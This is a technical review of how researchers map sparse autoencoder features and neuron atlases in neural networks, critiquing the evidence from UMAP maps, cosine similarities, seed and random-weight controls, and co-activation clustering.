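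Here an icon suggested a reading, and an experiment with natural images confirmed it. A detector for Latin text in another network, DenseNet121, survived retraining on chest X-rays, scoring 84 per cent before and 81 per cent after. But an outlier is not necessarily a fault. In a larger model, CLIP, the search returned six neurons. The strongest responded to white backgrounds, while the others seemed to detect rare but natural things. Bykov and colleagues also found neurons for India, China and Japan close together on CLIP's atlas, but this observation was not tested as the one about watermarks was.

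Later atlases made other changes to how closeness is measured. *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024) maps images by how they excite or inhibit a single feature. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) takes the 50 images that activate each neuron most and uses a separate CLIP model to turn them into a vector for that neuron. Its maps of three versions of ResNet50 all show areas for plants, animals, vehicles and textures. CLIP puts neurons from different networks in a common space, which the original atlases lacked. But two neurons can lie together because CLIP gives their images similar vectors, even if they have different roles in their network.

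## Neighbourhoods of features in Anthropic's dictionaries

Two papers from Anthropic map the features of sparse autoencoders much as DORA maps neurons. Each point is a decoder vector, and both papers report that features with related meanings lie close together.

### One small model, three dictionaries

Bricken and colleagues noticed that many of their features came in groups. Several were active on Arabic script, and several on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Larger dictionaries had more features per group. The dictionary with 512 features had one for base64, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. They call this feature splitting, because several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature in a smaller one.

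*Towards Monosemanticity* used UMAP to show how groups of features were arranged in the 512-dimensional activation space, putting the decoder vectors of all three dictionaries, 20,992 in total, on one map. (The interactive map of 4,608 points leaves out the largest dictionary.) The full map had tight clusters for base64, Arabic script and many other contexts. The paper says this "confirms" that "similar features have small angles between their dictionary vectors".

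A UMAP map cannot confirm how large the angles between features are. UMAP adjusts its scale around each point, so even a tight cluster could consist of nearly perpendicular vectors. An easy way to measure the angles is to compute the average cosine similarity within each group and compare it with the average for random pairs from the same dictionary. The comparison is necessary because the activations in this layer are never negative, so even unrelated features may point in somewhat similar directions.

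Bricken and colleagues give no such figures with the map. In their notes on training, they say that the three base64 features in the middle dictionary have similar decoder vectors, which is the right kind of evidence, but they don't quantify the similarity. They add that the encoder vectors, which determine when each feature is active, differ more. In a replication published with the paper, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder vectors. A map of encoder vectors could therefore look quite different.

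A map that combines several dictionaries can also show clusters that no single dictionary contains, even if the projection is perfect. All three dictionaries learned to rebuild the same activation vectors, so they find many of the same directions. If each had one feature for Arabic script and a perpendicular one for base64, the combined map would show two tight clumps of three points, one from each dictionary.

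Near-copies of this kind are common. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 features, trained on the same layer of the language model GPT-2. In the larger dictionary, 879 features had a counterpart in the smaller one with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, including one pair at 0.99. The other 657 had none.

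Splitting can also make features that are far apart in their own dictionary appear close together on a combined map. Suppose a broad feature in the small dictionary points along the average of three narrow features in the large one, and the narrow features have a cosine similarity of only 0.1 to each other (an angle of 84 degrees). The broad feature's similarity to each of them is √((1 + 2 × 0.1) / 3), or 0.63. On a combined map, the three narrow features gather around the broad one because it is a close neighbour of each, whereas a map of the large dictionary alone might scatter them. Showing that a dictionary contains a cluster therefore requires similarities measured within that dictionary alone.

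About one in ten points on the interactive map represents a feature that was never or almost never active. Of the 4,096 features in the middle dictionary, 168 were not active on any of 100 million text examples, and another 292 were active on fewer than one in a million. Bricken and colleagues regard the very rare features as an artifact of training the SAE. They excluded both groups from their other analyses, but the map shows the whole dictionary.

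### Feature splitting without the map

The evidence for feature splitting does not depend on UMAP, because Bricken and colleagues also compared features by when they are active. For each pair, they calculated the cosine similarity between the two features' activations twice, once over the tokens where the first feature is active and once over the tokens where the second is active. They linked the two features if the larger result exceeded about 0.4.

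Comparing two features only on the tokens where one of them is active can match a narrow feature with a broad one. If a broad feature is active at strength 1 on 100 tokens and a narrow one at strength 1 on four of them, their ordinary cosine similarity is 4 / (10 × 2), or 0.2. On the narrow feature's four tokens alone, it is 1. But a feature active almost everywhere would be linked to nearly all the others, so a link is convincing only when the text that activates the two features also supports it.

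It does fit their main example. One feature in the smallest dictionary is active on words like "the" in mathematical prose and makes nouns such as "denominator" and "remainder" more likely. The largest dictionary has a version for machine learning that makes "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, and a related feature for abstract algebra does the same for "quotient" and "subgroup". Features can merge as well as split from one dictionary to the next, so the links between them do not form a tree.

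The base64 features are an even clearer case. The smallest dictionary has one base64 feature, which is active on all base64 text. In the middle dictionary, one feature is active mainly on letters and another mainly on digits. This distinction helps the model predict text because its tokenizer merges neighbouring digits, so a second digit never follows a single-digit token. The digit feature therefore raises the probability that a digit comes next much less than the letter feature does.

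The researchers saw no obvious rule behind the third base64 feature until they noticed that it was strongly active on "ICAgICAg", which encodes six spaces. They then decoded the text that most strongly activated each of the three features, and only the third feature's examples contained base64 that decoded to ordinary characters. The larger dictionary had captured a real distinction in the text that the researchers had not been looking for.

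### The neighbourhood of the Golden Gate Bridge

Templeton and colleagues avoided part of the problem with the 2023 map by defining closeness before drawing their own map. They trained their dictionaries on Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its output, at the model's halfway point. They defined the closeness of two features as the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors in that space, and the UMAP map only displays it. Anyone with the vectors can therefore check which features are closest to a given one by ranking them by cosine similarity.

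Features for other places in San Francisco, such as Alcatraz and the Presidio, were close to a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Features for Lake Tahoe, Yosemite and nearby Solano County were further away, and those for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Médoc wine region and the Isle of Skye, were further still. Templeton and colleagues conclude that distance between decoder vectors roughly matches how closely the concepts are related. They describe this order but give no cosine values, so it is unclear how much closer the Alcatraz feature is than the Skye feature.

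Their account of the features around immunology relies much more on the picture. A cluster about weakened immune systems is near the top. Features for specific diseases, immune responses and organs are below it to the left, while antibodies and then techniques such as vaccination are below it to the right. A group about immunity in the legal and social sense is near the bottom, "quite separated from the rest". The features around inner conflict do not form clean clusters. Features for balancing trade-offs are near those for opposing principles and legal conflict, and relatively far from those for emotional struggle and guilt.

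A list of similarities to the central feature can't confirm these arrangements. If two features each have a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the centre, their similarity to each other can be anything from −0.5 to 1. The layout depends on the similarities among the surrounding features, which UMAP has to compress into two dimensions. The groups are plausible because their members share a topic, and UMAP wasn't given the topics. But checking the order of the groups and the gap around legal immunity would require a table of average similarities within and between groups. These neighbourhoods also combine all three dictionaries, so some close neighbours may be near-copies of the same feature.

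Templeton and colleagues saw feature splitting here too. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Any reading of these numbers has to allow for the many "dead" features, which were not active on any of 10 million tokens. They made up about 2 per cent of the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent of the middle one and 65 per cent of the largest.

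| Dictionary | Live features | San Francisco features | Expected if the topic kept its share of live features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1 | 1 |
| 4 million | 2.7 million | 2 | 2.7 |
| 34 million | 11.7 million | 11 | 11.4 |

The number of San Francisco features is almost exactly proportional to the size of the dictionary. The split into eleven therefore reflects dictionary size and is not evidence that the model knows San Francisco in unusual detail. The count also depends on how similar a feature must be to be included.

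Larger dictionaries also contain features that did not come from splitting. The two larger ones had a group of earthquake features in this neighbourhood, but none of the closest features in the smallest dictionary was related to earthquakes. Templeton and colleagues found that whether a concept has its own feature depends strongly on how often it occurs in the training text. A dictionary was more likely than not to include a concept if the concept's frequency was above a threshold slightly below 1 divided by the dictionary's number of live features. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60 per cent of them. A gap in a neighbourhood may therefore mean only that a topic is rare in the training text.

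For individual features, there is evidence from their effects on the model's output as well as from their position. When Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its maximum activation, the model began to identify itself as the bridge. To test a neighbourhood in a comparable way, researchers could amplify features at different distances from the bridge feature and measure whether the closer ones have effects more similar to its own.

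### Networks with random weights

Even exact cosine similarities describe the dictionary, which depends on the model, the text and the SAE's training. To separate the model's contribution from the text's, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the numbers within each of the small model's weight matrices and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model. Many of its features detected a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, and the researchers found no sensible interpretation for them. They concluded that training the model creates a richer structure than the text alone does.

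Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on much larger models, the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the trained models, on the same models before training, and on two versions with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. One of these two versions kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. In another control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so the same word never had the same vector twice.

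They sampled 100 features from each dictionary. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, explained each feature based on text that activated it, then used the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in other passages also activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The gap between trained and random versions was wider for the smallest models, which is consistent with what Bricken and colleagues found in a one-layer model. A high score is therefore poor evidence that a feature represents something the network learned.

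The features did differ between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one equally active on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models but stayed low in the random ones, because most of their features detected particular words. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still easy to explain. Heap and colleagues stress that SAEs may well capture much more from a trained network than from a random one, and that the usual average scores don't show this.

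Both studies compared individual features, but the same design could test neighbourhoods. The most informative version would keep the trained embeddings and randomise the other layers. The embeddings of "Alcatraz" and "Presidio" may already be similar, as word2vec vectors for related places are, and random layers could preserve that similarity because random matrices roughly preserve angles. If this network's dictionary also grouped San Francisco landmarks, the grouping would not be evidence of what the middle layers had learned. The separation of medical from legal immunity would be a better test, because the same word has to end up in two places depending on its context.

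### Dictionaries from different seeds

A neighbourhood can also depend on chance. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed. They then used an algorithm to pair the features one to one so as to maximise the average cosine similarity, once with decoder vectors and once with encoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

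Paulo and Belrose found that two dictionaries trained with different random seeds shared only 42 per cent of their features. When they compared nine seeds, about 35 per cent of a dictionary's features still had no match in any of the others. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30 per cent. Many of the unshared features had good explanations, so a single dictionary misses interpretable features that another run would find.

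These figures do not apply directly to Anthropic's dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose mostly used a newer type of SAE that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features at each token. SAEs with a sparsity penalty like Anthropic's agreed more across seeds, and earlier studies of smaller ones had found that over 90 per cent of features were shared. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, and Anthropic's largest has 256 times as many features as the Llama dictionaries. Bricken and colleagues compared dictionaries from two copies of their small model that were trained with different seeds. The median correlation between a feature's activations and those of its closest counterpart was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Templeton and colleagues' neighbourhoods come from one dictionary of each size, so it is not known how much of them a second run would reproduce.

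Paulo and Belrose's examples give little support to the idea that a neighbourhood can be stable even if its members are not. For example, another seed could divide the same region into eleven different San Francisco features. Unshared features usually had partners with unrelated meanings, although the algorithm had paired most features with their nearest neighbour in the other dictionary. One feature detected abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its partner detected word fragments, often in foreign languages. Their similarity was about 0.10. A direct test would be to find the 15 nearest neighbours of a shared feature's decoder vector in each dictionary and check whether both lists cover the same topics.

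### Are the features the right units?

Even if dictionaries of different sizes contain different features, one of them might still be the correct list. Leask and colleagues call a set of features canonical if it is unique, it is complete, and its features cannot be divided further. They tested the last two conditions.

To test completeness, they added features one at a time from the 1,536-feature GPT-2 dictionary to the 768-feature one and measured how the error of the rebuilt activations changed. Features with a close counterpart in the smaller dictionary tended to raise the error, because the sum then included the same information twice. Features whose highest similarity to any feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 tended to lower it, because they added information that dictionary lacked. For example, the smaller dictionary had no feature for the phrase "make sure", and its closest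 features had a similarity of only about 0.3. As with San Francisco and the earthquakes, a larger dictionary both splits old features and adds new ones.

To find out whether features can be divided, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 features. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each vector. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into pieces for scientists, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. GPT-4o mini then tried to identify the original feature from five candidates, given only explanations of the pieces. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 features, compared with 20 per cent by chance. However, the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder vectors.

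They attribute such combined features to the sparsity penalty. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes with six perpendicular directions. A small dictionary can learn these six and use two at a time. A large one can learn all nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use only one at a time, which the penalty favours.

The example also shows how training the dictionary could produce neighbourhoods. If the vector for "blue square" is the sum of the blue and square directions, scaled to length 1, its cosine similarity is 0.5 to "blue circle" and 0 to "red circle". Each combination then has four neighbours, two with the same colour and two with the same shape, although the network's own six directions have no neighbours. The neighbours are related, but the clusters come from how the SAE combined the directions.

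Bricken and colleagues had considered a similar explanation for features that detect a word in a particular context. One of their dictionaries had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to "the". They accept that the penalty may favour such combinations too strongly, but suspect that the model also uses them. Separate features for "the" and for physics can only add their predictions, whereas a single feature for "the" in physics can favour exactly the nouns that tend to follow. The meta-SAE does not settle this, because a vector that can be split into parts may still work as one unit in the model. Leask and colleagues also studied only two language models and no dictionaries as large as those for Claude 3 Sonnet. They advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

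### Mendel's argument about superposition

In Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* (2024), Jake Mendel drew a broader conclusion from feature maps. The superposition hypothesis, a large part of the motivation for SAEs, holds that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 exactly perpendicular directions, so any additional features must overlap a little with others. If lack of space were the only reason for the overlap, it would not matter which features were close to each other.

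Mendel uses a thought experiment to argue that the arrangement of features does matter. One person explains an activation space to another by listing its features, saying when each is active, and adding that any nearly perpendicular arrangement will do. The second person could then build a space with the same features active on the same text, but without the neighbourhoods. Mendel maintains that this copy would contain less information and that a model could make less use of it. Giving the second person the decoder vectors would fix the copy, but a huge table of numbers does not explain anything.

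Mendel's evidence is the rich structure of UMAP maps, feature splitting, and the discovery that the days of the week lie on a circle in order. The maps are the weakest of the three because UMAP can draw clumps even from random vectors, and combining dictionaries adds more clumps. A map can therefore look structured even if the positions carry no further information, a case in which Mendel expects a "random mess". Cosine neighbourhoods and feature splitting are better evidence because neither needs a map.

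In a review of the post, Adam Scherlis agreed with its main point, arguing that if features overlapped only for lack of space, their cosine similarities would be meaningless, and they plainly are not. A commenter on the LessWrong copy raised the possible objection that the correlations between all pairs of features determine their arrangement up to an overall rotation. One could therefore keep the superposition hypothesis, allow for correlated features, and treat the maps as a display of those correlations. But the commenter preferred a stricter version of the hypothesis, in which only the total interference with each feature matters, not which other features cause it, and considered that version refuted. Another reply proposed keeping superposition and also cataloguing the subspaces in which related features lie.

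Bricken and colleagues' earlier models of superposition assumed that features repel each other and spread out evenly, but by 2023 new results had already persuaded them that related features clump together. One reason may be that such features are active together. They think the more important reason is that the features have similar effects on the output. For example, the base64 features for letters and digits predict nearly the same next tokens. This explanation of neighbourhoods is testable and does not require abandoning superposition.

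Mendel leaves open whether superposition needs to be extended or replaced, and describes a case in which the features would be a by-product. In this case, the distance between any two sentences in a space matches their difference in meaning. Sentences about blue boats would lie near sentences about other blue things and near sentences about other boats. A clustering algorithm would find both groups because the text contains many sentences of each kind, but the space would not be built out of those groups. If training an SAE resembles clustering, it would find sensible features with sensible neighbours in such a space too.

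## Regions and whole-dictionary maps

Related features often lie close together in a dictionary, as they did around the Golden Gate Bridge feature of Templeton and colleagues. But the dictionary as a whole could still lack large regions, because thousands of these small families could be scattered at random. A family of features for Python errors would then be no closer to one for integrals than to one for San Francisco landmarks.

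In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for larger regions, which they compare to the lobes of a brain. They used a dictionary from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs. It has about 16,000 features and covers layer 12 of Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google.

### Grouping features by when they are active

Li and colleagues grouped features only by when they are active, because grouping them by position and then finding each group in one place on a map would prove nothing. They ran 50,000 documents through the model, took up to 1,024 tokens from each, and cut this text into blocks of 256 tokens. Two features co-occur in a block if both are active somewhere in it, even on different tokens, so the grouping reflects kinds of document more than kinds of word.

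Common features often co-occur by chance. The phi coefficient corrects for this:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √( n₁(N − n₁) n₂(N − n₂) )

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks in which both features are active, m₀₀ the number in which neither is, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers in which only one is. The first feature is active in n₁ blocks and the second in n₂, out of N in total. Phi is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. If each feature is active in 100 of 1,000 blocks, unrelated features would share about 10 blocks, for a phi of about 0. If they share 40, phi is (40 × 840 − 60 × 60) / (100 × 900), or 0.33.

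Li and colleagues also tried four other measures, but phi gave the best match with the decoder vectors. One of the four was the share of blocks in which two features agree. In the example, this share is 0.88 for the related pair and 0.82 for the unrelated one. The values are close because most of the agreement comes from blocks where neither feature is active.

They then used spectral clustering, an algorithm that divides a network of weighted links into a chosen number of groups, and coloured a t-SNE map of the decoder vectors by group. When they chose two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on ordinary English. When they chose three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. Each group lay mostly in its own area of the map. All five measures produced the region for code and mathematics.

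The clustering did not use positions, so areas of a single colour are evidence that activity and position are related. But the researchers chose the number of regions, because spectral clustering returns as many groups as the user requests. It also favours groups of similar size, so the two-way split, which put about half of the dictionary under code and mathematics, does not measure how many features they have.

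### What 954 standard deviations measure

Li and colleagues tested the match between activity and position in the original space in two ways. First, they made a second grouping using only the cosine similarities of the decoder vectors and compared it with the grouping by activity. They used adjusted mutual information, which measures how well one grouping predicts the other and is 1 for identical groupings and 0 on average for random ones. As a control, they shuffled the labels of the second grouping many times. The real value was 954 standard deviations above the mean of the shuffled values.

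For the second test, they trained a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict a feature's group from its decoder vector. They fitted it to 80 per cent of the features and measured its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies for each group, on the rest. The control replaced the decoder vectors with random directions of the same length. Accuracy with the real vectors was 74 standard deviations above the results for random directions.

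Chance cannot plausibly explain either figure. But neither figure measures how closely the regions match the geometry, because the standard deviation of the shuffled controls shrinks as the dictionary grows. For two groupings into equal halves, the standard deviation of the shuffled mutual information is about 1 divided by the number of features, or 0.00006 for 16,384 features. In that case, a result 954 standard deviations above chance is only about 0.06 out of a maximum of 1. In a dictionary a tenth of the size, the same mutual information would be about 95 standard deviations above chance.

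Li and colleagues do not state the effect sizes, but the plots in the first version of their paper allow an estimate. The axis for mutual information ends at about 0.06, in line with this calculation. With other numbers of groups, the mutual information reached about 0.2 at most. The axis for balanced accuracy runs from 0.5, which is chance for two groups, to about 0.8.

If both groupings split the features into equal halves, a mutual information of 0.06 means that they agree on about 64 per cent of features, compared with 50 per cent by chance. So dividing the dictionary by decoder vectors alone does not recover the split between code and English very well. A classifier trained on the labels can still separate the two with about 80 per cent accuracy. The region for code and mathematics is real, but it is not the main division in the geometry, and the classifier's accuracy does not suggest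 a gap around it.

Small families of similar features could also produce some of that accuracy, even without a large region. Li and colleagues found that a feature's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity have higher phi coefficients with it than random features do, though the effect was weaker in layer 0. They tested the classifier on a random fifth of the features, so most of a test feature's close neighbours stayed in the training set, and the classifier could learn the family's direction from them. Assigning each family entirely to the training set or the test set would remove this advantage.

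The mutual information is harder to explain this way. If features moved in families of ten, the dictionary would have about 1,600 independent units, and a value of 0.06 would still be about 95 standard deviations above chance. This makes it the better evidence for larger-scale structure. Neither test shows that training the model produced that structure. Showing that would require the controls described for smaller neighbourhoods, with untrained networks and new seeds.

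Li and colleagues also compared the shape of each dictionary with that of a Gaussian cloud, which has the same spread in every direction. In the dictionaries, the variance along successive principal axes fell much faster, roughly as a power law. The slope was −0.47 in layer 12, so the hundredth axis has about 11 per cent of the variance of the first. In layers 0 and 24 the slopes were about −0.25, so the hundredth axis has about a third. The decline was much less marked for the model's own activation vectors.

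Then they used the distances to near neighbours to estimate how clustered the features are, and again found the strongest clustering in the middle layers. These results come from the original vectors (reduced to 100 principal components), so t-SNE did not create them. But distances to near neighbours shrink whether features gather in two large regions or in 1,600 small families, and Li and colleagues do not settle what causes the clustering.

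### Parallelograms among features

At the smallest scale, Li and colleagues looked for the parallelograms known from word vectors, such as the one formed by "man", "woman", "king" and "queen". They calculated the difference between every pair of feature vectors and grouped similar differences. If two differences have the same direction but different lengths, the four features form a trapezoid.

This search among SAE features found mostly noise. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's activation vectors in early layers, using word pairs with known relations, such as countries and their capitals. Even these pairs were usually far from forming parallelograms. In layer 0, the main axis of variation among the differences between paired words' vectors corresponded to the length of each word's last token.

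For example, suppose one coordinate is 0 for a country and 1 for its capital, and another is the number of letters in the name. The difference from "Peru" to "Lima" is (1, 0), and from "Switzerland" to "Bern" it is (1, −7). The cosine similarity of these differences is 0.14, but it would be 1 without the letter count.

Li and colleagues call such directions distractors, and some had no recognisable meaning. They removed the distractors with linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which finds axes along which labelled groups differ a lot compared with the variation inside each group. Word pairs with the same relation then formed much tighter clusters, and the parallelograms became clearer.

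LDA requires pairs labeled by relation, so it can line up even random pairs by chance. Li and colleagues report no control with random pairs like the one that Liu, Bremer and colleagues ran on word vectors. They also showed the improvement only for activation vectors, not for the decoder vectors in which the first search had failed. They still write in the abstract that the dictionary contains parallelograms, but they softened the conclusion. In 2024 they wrote that these shapes "get revealed" when the distractors are removed, and in 2025 they changed this to "may be revealed".

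### A map with no visible structure

Other dictionaries have produced maps with no visible structure. Geneformer and scGPT are transformers, each trained on gene activity in about 30 million cells. They process the genes of a cell much as a language model processes the tokens of a text. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, trained an SAE for every layer of both models. Each Geneformer layer has vectors of 1,152 numbers, and its dictionary has 4,608 features. UMAP maps of the decoder vectors, made using cosine distance, were all "structureless point clouds".

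Kendiukhov explains this by the near-perpendicular arrangement of the decoder vectors, whose mean cosine similarity is 0.0007. But a mean this close to zero does not exclude tight groups. Take 16,384 features in groups of ten, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 inside each group and 0 between groups. Each feature has 9 close relatives among 16,383 others, so the mean over all pairs is

9 × 0.8 / 16,383 = 0.0004

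If the features in a dictionary of Geneformer's size fell into groups of five, with a similarity of 0.8 within each group and zero between groups, the mean similarity would be 4 × 0.8 / 4,607, or about 0.0007, which is the figure Kendiukhov reports. (The groups could not all be exactly perpendicular in 1,152 dimensions, but small positive and negative similarities between them would cancel in the mean.) UMAP would probably draw about 900 specks of five points each, which could still look like an even cloud from a distance.

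For vectors of length 1, the mean cosine is almost equal to the squared length of their average. A value near zero therefore means that the decoder vectors do not share an offset, unlike the skip-gram vectors that Mimno and Thompson found lying in a cone. It gives almost no information about small groups. The similarity of each feature to its nearest neighbour would be a much better measure of those.

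In *A Universal Vibe?*, Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026) looked for features in another Gemma model that were active more often when words such as "fire" and "sick" were slang than when they were literal. In each of two layers, they listed the 100 most slang-specific features for each language they studied (English, Hebrew and Russian). They found 9 features on all three lists in one layer and 10 in the other.

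| Decoder vectors compared | Mean cosine similarity, layer 9 | Mean cosine similarity, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 random features | 0.0007 | 0.0014 |
| Slang features shared by all three languages | 0.065 | 0.152 |

Kialy and colleagues chose these features by their activity, and selecting them this way did not guarantee the higher similarity. The group is loose, since 0.152 corresponds to an angle of 81 degrees. That figure is an average over 45 pairs, so it could also come from eight or nine pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and no alignment among the rest.

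Kendiukhov also writes that SAE decoder vectors are nearly perpendicular by design. However, the training minimised only reconstruction error, with 32 features active at a time, and had no term that pushed decoder vectors apart. The average absolute cosine similarity in Geneformer's dictionaries was 0.033 to 0.040, depending on the layer, while for random directions in 1,152 dimensions it would be about 0.024. The features are therefore somewhat less perpendicular than random directions, and may have structure that UMAP did not display.

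Another of Kendiukhov's results is more relevant to large regions. Features that tend to be active together formed 6 to 12 modules in each Geneformer layer, but two features from the same module had only slightly higher cosine similarity, on average, than two from different modules. Cohen's d, the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values, was 0.075. With a difference that small, a random pair from one module is more similar than a random pair from two modules only about 52 per cent of the time.

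This seems to contradict the result for Gemma, but the two measurements can give very different impressions of the same geometry. Suppose that a dictionary has two equal groups in a space of D dimensions, and that its features point in random directions apart from a small shift of length a, in opposite directions for the two groups. The average cosine similarity is then a² for two features from the same group and −a² for two from different groups, with a spread of about 1/√D. This gives

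Cohen's d = 2a²√D

A linear classifier instead uses each feature's position along the direction of the shift. The groups are centered at a and −a on this line, again with a spread of about 1/√D. The classifier's accuracy is the share of a bell curve that lies below a√D standard deviations.

For Geneformer's 1,152 dimensions, a Cohen's d of 0.075 corresponds to a shift of 0.033 and an accuracy of up to 87 per cent. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, an accuracy of 80 per cent needs a Cohen's d of only 0.03. Each pair of features contains very little information about the groups, but the classifier combines thousands of pairs. Geneformer has more than two modules, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show that the two dictionaries may be organised similarly. The colouring could explain part of the contrast between the pictures. Fitting a classifier to Geneformer's modules, with Li and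 colleagues' controls, would make the two results directly comparable.

After the UMAP maps failed, Kendiukhov drew the network of co-activations using a layout that pulls linked features together. In these pictures each module formed its own area. This was to be expected, because Kendiukhov had found the modules by searching the same network for densely linked groups. Another map, based on each feature's entries in gene databases, also showed the modules. Kendiukhov regards it as independent confirmation, but those entries come from the 20 genes that activate each feature most, and features active on the same genes also tend to be active together.

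### Decoder vectors, co-activation and descriptions

The maps of Geneformer's dictionary changed completely with their input, although the features were the same. Researchers now draw maps of features from three main kinds of input:

| Input | Two features lie close together if | What else can produce a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder vectors | they add similar vectors to the rebuilt activation | near-copies of one feature |
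| Co-activation | they are active on the same tokens or passages | the choice of texts and the length of the passages |
| Text descriptions | a language model described them in similar words | the wording and the program that compares texts |

Two features with similar decoder vectors need not be active on the same tokens, as *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) points out. Suppose one feature is active on "they" and another on "he" and "she". These pronouns have similar grammatical roles, so the two decoder vectors might be similar, but the features wouldn't be active on the same token. They would then be neighbours on a map of decoder vectors and far apart on a map of co-activation by token. If we instead measured co-activation within passages of 256 tokens, as Li and colleagues did, the features might be neighbours again, because many passages contain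 both kinds of pronoun.

Such disagreements can be informative. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) proposes checking whether each recognisable arrangement of features matches the features' co-activation. Li and colleagues' two tests do this for whole regions. This check can't be done with a map that uses only one kind of input.

A numerical check also has to measure the objects plotted on the map. *Beyond Accuracy* compares two versions of a model that detects suicidal ideation, one trained on Reddit posts and the other on a mix that included synthetic posts about neglected topics. On UMAP maps of the decoder vectors, features for topics such as immigration were few and scattered in the first version, but more numerous and often in compact areas in the second. The paper's measurement instead compares the average feature activations for posts about a topic with those for unrelated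 Reddit posts. For immigration, the cosine distance between these averages rose from 0.015 in the first version to 0.199 in the second.

This shows that the second model responds more distinctively to posts about immigration. It does not test whether the decoder vectors of the immigration features lie closer together, as the compact areas on the map suggest. The posts about each topic were synthetic, while the unrelated ones came from Reddit, so part of the increase may come from the second model having learned to recognise generated text.

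*Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), from Google's PAIR group, uses UMAP to map all 16,384 features of a Gemma Scope dictionary. Hussein and colleagues coloured the features by cluster and used a language model to name the clusters. They observe that many features concern programming, and suggest that the reason is the training data. Their observation fits the region for code and mathematics that Li and colleagues found. However, Hussein and colleagues do not say whether they projected the decoder vectors or something else, such as the features' text labels, so it is unclear what closeness on their map means.

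Counting the labels about code would test the observation without a map. Even an exact count would describe the dictionary better than it describes the model's activity, because features differ enormously in how much they are used. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs with 4,000 to 128,000 features each. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active features accounted for 7.8 per cent of the total activation on an input. On most maps each of these ten gets one dot, the same as a feature that is hardly ever active. (Li and colleagues scaled their dots by frequency.)

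Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, mapped only written descriptions of features. For each of 36,864 features of the small language model SmolLM2, they gave GPT-5 mini 16 passages that strongly activated the feature and asked for a short explanation. A text encoder, which is a separate network, turned each explanation into a vector. Their tool, Concept Explorer, arranges these vectors with HUMAP, a version of UMAP that first shows a selection of representative points and lets the user open the area around each one. The map had clusters for punctuation and for programming terms and symbols, and inside the punctuation cluster they found a rare feature for dashes and list markers.

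This map is a useful index to a large dictionary, since a user can find the features about punctuation in one place. But it is weak evidence about SmolLM2, because a text encoder places explanations about punctuation near each other regardless of the decoder vectors. Heap and colleagues got usable explanations even for features of networks with random weights, so a map of those explanations would probably also have clusters for punctuation and code.

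Errors in the explanations also misplace features on the map. The explanation for one SmolLM2 feature mentions file extensions and abbreviations, but also the words "eyes", "dry" and "nasal". The feature appears under programming, symbols and emojis, where a reader interested in medicine is unlikely to look.

In *Visual Exploration of Feature Relationships in Sparse Autoencoders with Curated Concepts*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that whole-dictionary UMAP maps distort neighbourhoods and contain so many overlapping points, some for poor features, that showing everything at once may not be useful. Their tool starts from a list of concepts, such as 1,448 everyday things in 53 categories. For each concept, it retrieves the features whose text explanations resemble it, from dictionaries of about 65,000 features for each layer of Gemma-2-2b.

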